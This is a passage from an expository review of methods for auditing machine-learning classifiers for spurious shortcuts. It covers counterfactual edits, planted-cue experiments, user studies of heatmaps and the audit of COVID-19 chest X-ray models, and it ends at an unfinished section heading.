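Cohen and colleagues tested the method by planting a cue in a smiling classifier. They added 0.3 times the score of an arched-eyebrows classifier to the smiling classifier's score. In their example image, the relative change for arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97, and the eyebrows visibly changed in the counterfactual. This was an easy test, because they used the same eyebrow classifier to plant the cue and to detect it.

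A harder test used Waterbirds, composite pictures in which waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land. The researchers compared an ordinary model with two trained using methods meant to reduce reliance on spurious features. GroupDRO minimises the error for the group on which the model does worst, and JTT trains a second time with more weight on the examples the model got wrong. They measured the AUC on pictures chosen for their misleading backgrounds.

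| Training | Relative change, water | Relative change, land | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.35 | −0.36 | 0.69 |
| GroupDRO | 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.92 |
| JTT | 0.42 | −0.43 | 0.65 |

Models with a smaller relative change performed better when backgrounds were misleading. This is encouraging, but the result covers only three models. It is also unclear what counts as a low value, since the GroupDRO model still had a relative change of 0.25 despite its high AUC. The autoencoder was trained on a very broad collection of photographs and altered birds poorly, which may have obscured the difference.

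Counterfactual explanations can also distinguish features a model relies on from features that are only correlated with the label in the data. In a set of celebrity faces, being male and having a big nose were strongly correlated, but the classifiers for the two showed little alignment. The classifiers for pointy noses and smiling were strongly aligned, although the labels were only weakly correlated. The classifiers shared every layer except the last, so some of the alignment may come from the shared layers.

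Cohen and colleagues describe two ways the second classifier can mislead an auditor. If a classifier for cows and a classifier for chickens both respond to beaches, they will appear aligned even though neither uses the other animal. And if a supposed beach classifier actually detects cows, its output won't change when the beach disappears from a counterfactual, so the auditor will miss the audited model's reliance on beaches. The autoencoder causes a similar problem, because the search can't reveal a cue that the autoencoder can't change.

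### Adding and removing a suspected shortcut

Weng and colleagues built FastDiME mainly for intervention tests. A separate classifier, trained to recognise the suspected shortcut, guides the diffusion model, and the audited model is not used to make the picture. Given a chest X-ray with a pacemaker, FastDiME produces the same X-ray without one, and the auditor compares the audited model's predictions for the two pictures. An automatic mask, updated as the picture develops, confines the edit to a small region. FastDiME took 46 minutes to generate edits for 1,000 faces, compared with about 12 hours for DiME, the method it is based on.

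Editing only the pacemaker out of an image is a stronger test than comparing accuracy on patients with and without pacemakers, because the two groups may differ in other ways. If pacemakers tend to occur with a certain text marker, the edit can show which of the two the model uses, but the comparison can't. The edit also requires no diagnoses for the test images.

Weng and colleagues tested this on models whose reliance on the shortcut they could control. They trained each model on data in which 50%, 75% or 100% of the positive examples contained the shortcut. At 50%, the shortcut carried no information about the label. The table gives the average absolute change in predicted probability when they added or removed the shortcut in a balanced test set.

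| Task | Shortcut | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler marks | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Age | Smile | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The change grows with the bias in every row, but it isn't zero for the balanced models. For pacemakers it is 0.12, and an auditor without a baseline could easily raise a false alarm. At 75% the pacemaker change is only slightly higher, at 0.15, although the model's AUC falls from 0.80 on data like its training data to 0.71 on balanced data.

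Keeping the sign of each change separates these two models better. Removing a pacemaker lowered the predicted probability by 0.14 on average in the 75% model, but raised it by 0.01 in the balanced one. Most of the balanced model's changes therefore cancelled out, as you would expect if they were side effects of the editing. For chest drains and ruler marks, the 75% models reacted mainly when the shortcut was added, so an auditor should test both adding and removing it. The absolute change is still worth reporting, because real effects in opposite directions would also cancel out in the signed average.

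The generative model may have learned spurious correlations of its own. If most patients with pacemakers in its training data also had enlarged hearts, the generative model might shrink the heart when removing the pacemaker, and a change in the audited model's prediction would then be correct. To reduce this risk, Weng and colleagues trained the pacemaker detector only on diseased patients, among whom having a pacemaker can't be correlated with having the disease. The mask also helps, but some of their edits to faces still changed more than the smile. The method suits local objects and would need changes to handle a property of the whole image, such as tint.

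### Finding and testing cues in text

Text is easier to edit, and a short program can often check whether a cue is present. *UNMASK* uses this to automate both the search for cues and the intervention tests. Its main experiments concern pairs of sentences. The classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. The procedure has three stages:

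1. **Propose.** A language model, GPT-4o, reads small batches of examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns. It writes each one as an executable rule, such as "the second sentence contains *no*, *not* or *never*". After removing duplicates and faulty rules, the program keeps those that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another.
2. **Screen.** The program selects counter-examples, in which the cue is present but its usual label is wrong. If the classifier predicts that label more often there than when the cue is absent, the cue passes.
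3. **Verify.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue without changing the correct label. The rule checks that the cue has gone, and another language model checks the label. The cue counts as verified if its removal lowers the predicted probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points and the effect is statistically significant.

The program selected ten cues from 625 suggestions. All ten passed the screening for two widely used text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, but only nine passed verification for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Screening alone would have overstated RoBERTa's reliance on these cues. The table shows four of them. The odds ratio measures how strongly the cue predicts the label in the data, where 1 means no association. The changes shown are for BERT.

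| Cue | Usual label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change (points) | Verified for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

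*UNMASK* correctly argues that a cue's strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a classifier relies on it, but the cue it uses as evidence is a poor example. That cue had the strongest association in the data and failed the test for both classifiers. However, its average effect on BERT was larger than that of the cue above it, which passed, so it may have failed because the test had only 27 edited pairs.

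In film reviews, the program selected words such as "excellent" and "terrible", but none of the cues tested passed verification. The average change was less than one point. This makes sense because the edits had to preserve the reviewer's opinion, and a classifier that detects the opinion should give the same answer when the wording changes.

Verifying that a model relies on a cue doesn't show that the cue is spurious. For classifiers of toxic comments, removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points, but an insult is reasonable evidence of toxicity. The effects of roughly 43–52 points for mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation are much more worrying.

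Those figures are upper limits for individual cues, because GPT-4o removed all the verified cues in a comment at once. The edits can change other things, such as length or tone. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label. Most of the errors were in the sentence pairs, where 5 of 50 edits weakened the original meaning, for example by replacing "never" with "rarely". Some of the measured change may therefore come from the model responding correctly to a sentence with a different meaning. The method also can't find a cue that nobody could express as a simple rule, such as a writer's style.

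### Edits to the inputs of large language models

Recent work applies the same kind of test to larger language models. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, asked six open models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, whether solutions to maths problems were correct. After each solution they added a sentence in which the user called it correct, called it incorrect, or expressed uncertainty. Swapping only this sentence measures how much the model relies on the user's opinion:

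shift = logit *p*(input with opinion *s*) − logit *p*(input with opinion *s′*)

Here *p* is the predicted probability that the solution is correct, and logit *p* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The average shift over many inputs measures how strongly the model relies on the shortcut.

In a test set where the opinions tended to be misleading, the models' average AUC was 0.113 without any special training, far worse than chance. Averaging each prediction over all three versions of the sentence raised the AUC to 0.609. The models had therefore been following the user's opinion almost all the time, and were not much good at grading without it. Averaging had a much smaller effect when the task was to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies and the edit swapped the person's gender, raising the AUC only from 0.762 to 0.792.

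In *SWEET*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant conditions to maths problems without changing the correct answers. Average accuracy across five sets of problems fell from 75.4% to 66.4% for a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and from 60.0% to 46.1% for one with 8 billion. The models often used the irrelevant conditions in their solutions or repeatedly doubted sound steps. This evidence is less specific than evidence from swapping an opinion, because an added condition also makes the problem longer and may make it harder to read. The drop in accuracy shows that irrelevant text affects the answer, but it does not identify a particular feature that the model learned to associate with the answer.

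Swapping an opinion leaves the rest of the input unchanged. Gender is harder to swap because it affects names and pronouns throughout a biography, and Matton and colleagues used another language model to make those edits. Their method assumes that this model changes nothing else and that the auditor already knows the shortcut and all its possible values.

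## Can explanations expose a spurious feature that nobody suspected?

An auditor can use an intervention test only on a feature they already suspect. If nobody has noticed that some X-rays carry a hospital's tag, the auditor won't think to erase it and has to hope that an explanation draws attention to it. Researchers have tested whether explanations do this by using planted cues, spurious features that they add to the training data themselves so that they know what an audit should find.

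### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known evidence that they can comes from *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

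Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were right. The other two misclassified a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
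|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but this was an easy test. The two mistakes were strong clues, and 12 students had thought of the snow before they saw any explanation. Also, no control group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look.

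In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a larger version with control groups and 242 people recruited online. Each person saw 15 photographs with the classifier's predictions, half of which were wrong, in three batches of five. After each batch, they tried to predict the classifier's output for seven new photographs, this time without explanations. One control group never saw explanations, and another saw sham explanations that marked the visually striking parts of each picture and had nothing to do with the classifier.

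In the last round, people who had seen no explanations predicted the classifier's output correctly 62.9% of the time, and those who had seen sham explanations did so 61.4% of the time. Accuracy was 84.1% with Grad-CAM, 78.1% with occlusion and 78.0% with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. These three methods were significantly better than no explanation, while integrated gradients and plain gradients were not. This is good evidence that some heatmaps can help people discover a visible cue they haven't been told about.

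The same methods did not help with an ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that this is because a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the network, but not which features of that part mattered. The location is enough to reveal that a network relies on a patch of snow, but not how it uses the ears of two similar foxes. Across their three datasets, explanations helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, although three datasets are too few to confirm this.

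Text has an advantage here, because a highlighted word shows the reader both where the cue is and what it is. Ribeiro and colleagues compared two classifiers that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One had an accuracy of 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on web pages from other sources, because the posts contained clues such as authors' names. The other, trained after the researchers had removed many such clues, had accuracies of 88.6% and 69.0%. After seeing explanations for six posts, most crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning chose the second classifier, although the first was more accurate on held-out posts. Choosing between two classifiers is easier than judging one alone. The workers also did better when an algorithm picked posts that covered the most important words than when the posts were random.

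### Planting a tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a harder test in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their models estimated age groups from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, and identified ten dog breeds. In each task, they added a cue (a small hospital tag, a vertical stripe or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

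They checked each model's reliance on the cue with a spurious score. They took images that lacked the cue and that the model did not assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and counted how many moved into that class:

spurious score = P(model predicts the cue's class once the cue is added | it predicted another class without the cue)

This score is a flip rate in one direction. Models counted as defective if they scored above 0.85, and as sound if they scored below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well explanations work for a model that relies moderately on a cue.

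A variant of the small model shows why a cue that is usually absent is hard to find. Let *t* be 1 if a picture has a tag and 0 if it doesn't, and let the score be *s* = *a* + 3*t*, where *a* is the evidence from the animal. An untagged picture with *a* = −1 scores −1, so the label is "coyote". Adding the tag raises the score to 2 and changes the label to "bobcat", so the spurious score for "bobcat" is 1. But the score of any untagged picture is just *a*, as in a model that ignores tags. With an untagged baseline, the animal gets all the attribution, and the auditor sees nothing wrong. If a fifth of the training pictures have tags and the baseline is their average instead, the missing tag gets an attribution of (0 − 0.2) × 3 = −0.6, which would appear on a heatmap as a faint mark in an empty corner.

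Adebayo and colleagues measured how well heatmaps worked by comparing pairs of them with a standard index of visual similarity. On this index, 0.2–0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. They made three comparisons:

- **Known cue:** the defective model's map for an image with the cue, against an ideal map that highlights only the cue. High similarity is good.
- **Unknown cue:** the defective model's map for an image without the cue, against a sound model's map for the same image. High similarity is bad, because nothing in the map would warn the auditor.
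- **False alarm:** the two models' maps for an image with the cue. High similarity is bad, because the sound model looks defective.

The table gives the range over four methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that keeps only positive signals on the way back through the network.

| Images | Cue | Known cue | Unknown cue | False alarm |
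|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands (bone age) | Tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.35–0.75 | 0.51–0.68 |
| Knees | Tag | 0.47–0.76 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.45–0.69 |
| Dogs | Tag | 0.71–0.88 | 0.39–0.64 | 0.59–0.73 |
| Hands (bone age) | Blur | 0.13–0.21 | 0.24–0.64 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Knees | Blur | 0.13–0.31 | 0.22–0.67 | 0.33–0.58 |
| Dogs | Blur | 0.29–0.35 | 0.33–0.71 | 0.47–0.73 |

The defective models' maps usually highlighted a tag when the picture contained one, and the results for stripes were similar. The maps failed to reveal blur, even though the models relied on it just as heavily.

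The false alarms are more worrying, because they undermine the apparent success with tags. Adebayo and colleagues found that the sound models' maps still had a similarity of 0.41–0.81 to the ideal map for a tag. For dogs, the plain gradient maps of sound models matched the ideal map slightly better (0.76) than those of defective models (0.71). An auditor who saw the tag highlighted in one of these maps would have learned almost nothing about whether the model relied on it.

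The results for unknown cues are harder to interpret. The paper concludes that the maps give no warning if the auditor sees only images without the cue. Yet for three of the four methods, the similarity between the defective and sound models' maps of untagged images was only 0.32–0.42. Two separately trained models can have different maps for many reasons, however. In practice, an auditor has no sound version of the model to compare it with, and wouldn't know which differences to worry about.

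Two other kinds of explanation also required the auditor to suspect a particular feature first. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept, such as "hospital tag", that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them, but it missed the blur, and the scores for other concepts didn't reveal a problem. The other method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It could reveal a cue only if the auditor started from a test image that contained it.

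### Would people have deployed the defective model?

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About a quarter were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter were unfamiliar with machine learning. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious features but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

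| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations gave the defective model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 in the control group. The difference was statistically significant, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so they doubted the model without clearly rejecting it. Only people who received both a warning and TCAV explanations gave it a median rating below 3.

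"Ineffective" may be slightly too harsh. Unwarned users of SmoothGrad and TCAV rated the defective model a point lower than the sound one, which might lead a careful team to test further. The influential training images, by contrast, seem to have made people equally sceptical of both models.

The ratings also only roughly measure whether people noticed the cue. The warned control group rated the defective model higher than the sound one, which suggests the ratings are quite noisy. People may also notice a problem without objecting to it. In pilot studies reported in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) found that participants considered a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

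### Information that people don't see

Perhaps the explanations did contain evidence of the spurious feature, but people couldn't recognise it. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested this by replacing the person with a second classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. The second classifier was trained on explanations from 70 models of each kind to tell which kind of model an explanation came from. The researchers then measured its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models. They call this accuracy the Explainer Divergence Score, where 50% is no better than guessing.

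The cues were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image. The images came from two collections of simple computer-generated shapes. The table gives the scores for heatmaps from integrated gradients. The last column covers only images that lacked the cue and belonged to a class not linked to it.

| Collection | Cue | All images | No cue, unrelated class |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 79.9% | 59.0% |
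| dSprites | Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% |
| dSprites | Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% |
| 3dshapes | Square | 100% | 100% |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 98.7% | 98.4% |

On 3dshapes, the second classifier recognised the defective models almost perfectly from heatmaps of images unrelated to the cue. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that would have alerted a person. The classifier also detected the effect of noise over the whole image almost as easily as that of the square, even though such noise has no specific location for a heatmap to highlight.

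They also criticise the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a simple test with artificial heatmaps, an ideal explanation and pure noise received similar scores, 1.000 and 0.965 on the known-cue measure and 0.991 and 0.996 on the unknown-cue measure. The second classifier separated the two much better, with 82.3% accuracy for the ideal explanation and 51.2% for noise. The criticism may apply less to X-rays and dogs, where the same measures varied far more.

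The result doesn't show that an auditor could find an unsuspected cue, because the second classifier learned from 70 models that relied on the cue it had to detect, and an auditor who could train those models would already know the cue. The experiment also doesn't show that a classifier trained on squares would detect a stripe. The classifier may even have detected some other trace of training on altered images rather than reliance on the cue. The study shows that heatmaps can contain information about a cue that people overlook, but it doesn't give an auditor a way to extract that information from a single model.

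### Heatmaps that follow bright shapes

The false alarms have a possible explanation, which is that many attribution methods highlight whatever stands out in a picture. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. They trained networks on three versions of the photographs:

- **Confounded:** the watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
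- **Balanced:** it was on half of each.
- **No watermark:** it was on none.

The confounded models learned to use the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on pictures like their training data and 0.79 on balanced pictures, while the balanced models had an AUC of 0.89 on both.

The researchers then applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, to test pictures with and without the watermark. For each heatmap they computed

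relative importance = average |φ| in the watermark's area ÷ average |φ| over the whole image

This ratio was around 2 for all three kinds of model when the watermark was present and around 1 when it was absent. If heatmaps showed what a model had learned, the ratio would have been high mainly for the confounded models. Across all three kinds, the presence of the watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the training data were confounded or balanced explained only 2–3%. The ratio was highest for the models trained without watermarks. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use a model, also highlighted the watermark.

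A further experiment used the same pictures stored with 0 as white instead of black. They looked the same, and networks trained on them were about as accurate as before. But two of the methods, a version of SHAP and one version of LRP, now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. This is probably the same kind of baseline effect that makes integrated gradients ignore black pixels, because a pale watermark has values close to 0 when white is stored as 0.

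They found much the same with lightness, a property of the whole image. They darkened half of a set of animal photographs and brightened half of a set of vehicle photographs. Networks trained on these had an AUC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 when brightness no longer indicated the class. With four of the five methods, the share of attribution that went to lightness rose in bright pictures and fell in dark ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth, an older method called deconvolution, correctly gave lightness extra importance in both dark and bright pictures, and only for the confounded networks, but it had not succeeded in the same way with the watermark.

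Clark and colleagues argue that researchers should re-examine earlier successes, including the heatmaps that highlighted a source tag on horse pictures. The heatmaps may have highlighted the tag only because it was conspicuous. The finding that the horse classifier relied on the tag still stands, because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it with intervention tests.

The study probably overstates how little heatmaps depend on the model. It used absolute values, which discard the sign of each attribution, and the sign can help to separate a model that uses a cue from one that doesn't. It also tested only one type of network. A balanced model might also legitimately use the watermark's pixels to work out what is underneath, in which case highlighting them would be correct. Still, the comparison between confounded and balanced models is close to the question an auditor has to answer, and the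 heatmaps barely differed between the two.

### Why some cues come to light and others don't

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because the experiments differ in how visible the cue was. A person can point to snow, tags and authors' names. Blur and brightness are not distinct items that a person can point to, so viewers who don't suspect them are unlikely to infer them from a heatmap.

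Prior knowledge helps mostly by telling the auditor where to look. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing attributions for images that contain the suspected cue, and for the class that the cue favours. Both steps are simple for somebody who suspects a hospital tag on the X-rays of young children. Somebody with no suspicion can only take a sample of images and hope that it includes the cue. If a share *p* of the images contain it, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen images does is

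1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The source tag was on about a fifth of the horse pictures, so a sample of ten would have an 89% chance of including it. If a cue were in 1% of images, a sample of 50 would have only about a 40% chance of including it, and the auditor would need about 300 images to reach 95%. The auditor would then still have to notice the cue. The students in the husky experiment had a much easier job, because their ten pictures included both a case where snow misled the model and one where the lack of snow did.

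It also matters whether a person inspects the explanations or a statistical test is applied to them. In the watermark study, the difference between confounded and balanced models was far too small to see in a single heatmap, but it was consistent enough across the test pictures for a statistical test to detect it clearly. Cardozo and colleagues' second classifier used differences of this kind. However, such tests require other models for comparison, and somebody has to decide how those models should differ from the audited one. The same is true of OSCAR. SpRAy doesn't require comparison models, but a person has to interpret its clusters.

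### User studies of counterfactual images and single-feature curves

None of the experiments above tested counterfactual images or ICE curves. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) found only a few papers that had tested counterfactual explanations of images on users. The study by Sixt and colleagues is the most relevant because participants were asked to find planted cues.

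The study used two invented animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks were also linked to the species, but its posture and the background were not. The classifier was an invertible network, which turns an image *x* into a list of features *z* and can turn any such list back into an image. The score is *w* · *z* + *b*, so the most direct way to change it is to add a multiple of *w* to *z*. Running the network backwards then turns the changed features into an image. Because the classifier itself makes this image, no separate generative model can introduce associations of its own. The method works only for invertible networks.

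The study recruited 240 people and kept the answers of 192. One group saw rows of counterfactual images. Another saw a grid of 50 ordinary images sorted by the classifier's score, with no explanations. Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The table gives the percentage who were right.

| Attribute | Relevant? | Image grid | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
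| Leg position | Yes | 85.9% | 100% |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% |

The overall difference was not statistically significant, so the counterfactuals were no clear improvement on a sorted grid of images, which takes almost no work to make. They did help people find the colour cue, which was the stronger of the two planted cues and the harder one to spot in the grid. But they also caused more false alarms about the background. The counterfactuals had changed the background colour slightly, by 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour. Of the 21 people who said they had noticed this, 12 concluded that the background mattered. Delzer and Bender recommend that each counterfactual ideally change only one concept, which would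 avoid this kind of mistake.

A third group saw concepts that an algorithm had extracted from the network, with the matching regions highlighted. They were right only 32% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and in every image, and they couldn't tell whether a highlighted animal meant that its colour, shape or legs mattered.

Sixt and colleagues also measured the classifier's reliance on each attribute by changing one at a time. Changing the block shape, which the classifier had learned to use, flipped 3.9% of predictions. Changing the background, which it had not learned to use, flipped 2.6%, so the flip rate hardly distinguished the two. The direction of the score changes did distinguish them, because changes in block shape explained 31% of the variation in how the score moved, while changes in the background explained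 less than 1%. An auditor who finds a low flip rate should therefore check whether the score moves consistently in one direction.

The questionnaire named all five attributes, which made the task easier than a real search for an unknown cue because nobody had to think of colour unprompted.

The user study closest to a test of ICE curves is *Interpreting Interpretability*, by Kaur, Nori and colleagues. They interviewed and observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about how they used two tools to uncover common problems with models. One tool was SHAP. The other plots the separate effect of each feature in a generalised additive model, which adds these effects up. The ICE curves of such a model are all parallel, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice curves that cross.

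An auditor who suspects no particular feature could also draw a curve for every feature, but would then have to look through hundreds of plots. Inouye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Dependence Plots*, use a program to pick out the interesting ones. Their method can also vary several features together or move through the latent space of a generative model, so it could in principle find a property of an image that was never recorded as a feature. The auditor would see the images change along with the score, but would still have to work out which property was changing.

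## What have audits of real prediction tasks found?

When researchers plant a spurious cue, they can check an audit against a known answer. Real prediction tasks have no known answer, so auditors have to combine several kinds of evidence to decide whether a model relies on a spurious feature. One unusually thorough audit examined models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

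In 2020, researchers published many models for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays, often with high test scores. X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so developers often took all the positive images from one collection and all the negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the collections then predicts the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) call this worst-case confounding in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*.

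Even a weaker link between hospital and diagnosis can produce a high score. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) pooled X-rays from two hospital systems with different rates of pneumonia. Ranking patients only by their hospital system's pneumonia rate, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861. In the COVID-19 data, ranking patients by the collection their X-ray came from would give a perfect AUC of 1.

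The developers had mostly published instructions for building their models instead of the trained models. DeGrave and colleagues therefore built a representative model and, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, audited hundreds of variants of it. They used two datasets:

- **Dataset I** imitated the published ones. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays that others had gathered from journal figures and websites. The negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital.
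- **Dataset II** was meant to be less confounded. Both its positive and its negative images came from the Valencia region of Spain, although the negatives came from one hospital, the positives came from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

Models trained on Dataset I did well on held-out images from the same dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. This presumably means half of their advantage over guessing, since half of an AUC of 0.9 would be worse than chance. Models trained on Dataset II also did much worse on Dataset I. This surprised DeGrave and colleagues, who had expected data from a single region to contain fewer shortcuts.

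A drop in performance at a new hospital can have other causes, and they tested three:

- **The network was too complex.** Two simpler models, one of them a logistic regression, generalised no better.
- **The training task was too complicated.** The main network learned to recognise 14 other chest conditions along with COVID-19. Training it on a single label didn't help.
- **The labels meant different things.** X-rays from journal figures probably show visible disease, whereas many of the Spanish patients had only a positive laboratory test. The gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

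This left shortcuts as the best explanation but didn't identify them. DeGrave and colleagues used explanation methods to identify them after the external test had exposed the failure, so the explanations helped account for the failure but did not predict it. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), the researchers had suspected a problem from the start because of how developers had assembled the data.

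### From saliency maps to swapped markers

They first made saliency maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case COVID-negative images from the training data. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as they should. Many also highlighted laterality markers, the letters that show left or right on an X-ray. The style of these markers differed between the two collections. Other maps highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't normally use these regions to look for COVID-19.

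These maps would be weak evidence by themselves. DeGrave and colleagues' claim that such methods provably highlight only important pixels is too strong, given the impossibility theorem that Bilodeau and colleagues published two years later. The markers are also conspicuous, and heatmaps tend to highlight conspicuous things whether or not the model relies on them.

As a second source of evidence, the researchers trained two generative networks, one to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. An image converted and then converted back had to match the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. The networks changed the opacity of the lungs, as real disease would, but they also frequently added or removed laterality markers and annotations, and they altered the image borders.

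The altered X-rays look like counterfactual explanations, but they were generated without the audited classifiers, so they show how the collections differ rather than which features a classifier uses. DeGrave and colleagues therefore ran the classifiers on these images, and the predictions reliably switched to the new class. The alterations must have included most of the features that the classifiers used, but the test doesn't show whether the lungs or the markers mattered more.

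An intervention test separated the two. The researchers swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and changed nothing else. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. They ran a similar test for patient position, because the shoulders tended to be nearer the top of the image in positive X-rays. The table gives the change in the predicted log odds (the logit) of COVID-19. The last column follows from the reported *p*-values.

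| Change to the X-ray | Change in log odds | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive image gets the negative image's marker | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image gets the positive image's marker | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders in a negative image moved to the top corners | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

A change of 13.85 multiplies the predicted odds by about a million. The random patches are an important control because any crude edit might disturb a network. Almost none of them had as large an effect as the marker. But each row describes a single image, so the table shows that a marker can have an enormous effect on a prediction, not how often it decides one. Measuring that would require a flip rate over many X-rays.

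### Shortcuts that work at other hospitals too

DeGrave and colleagues warn against attributing the performance left at the new hospitals to real signs of disease. They found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray projection (whether the beam passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front) at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If COVID-19 is more common among men in both places, or if both take front-to-back images of their sickest patients, a model can use these shortcuts in both. The difference in patient position also appeared in both datasets.

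A model can therefore pass an external test and still rely on spurious features. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from detecting the disease. Their conclusion follows if shortcuts caused the entire drop in performance and also contributed to the performance that remained, but the team didn't measure how much of the remaining performance depended on shortcuts.

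A reassuring test result also proved little in a more recent study of brain scans. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) examined a popular collection of scans in which the healthy images and the tumour images came from different sources. A simple classifier that used only file properties, such as image dimensions and file size, separated the tumour images from the healthy ones with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 0.959. The best of nine neural networks scored 0.989. The networks were not given the file properties, but they may have detected traces of the source in the pixels.

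When Vangala and colleagues tested the networks on a second collection, balanced accuracy for identifying the type of tumour fell by only 0.03 on average. But the second collection was one of the sources of the first, so this was not strictly an external test, even though they had removed the shared images. They also found that about 28% of the attribution lay outside the brain. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of each image lies outside the brain.

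### Better data and ten published designs

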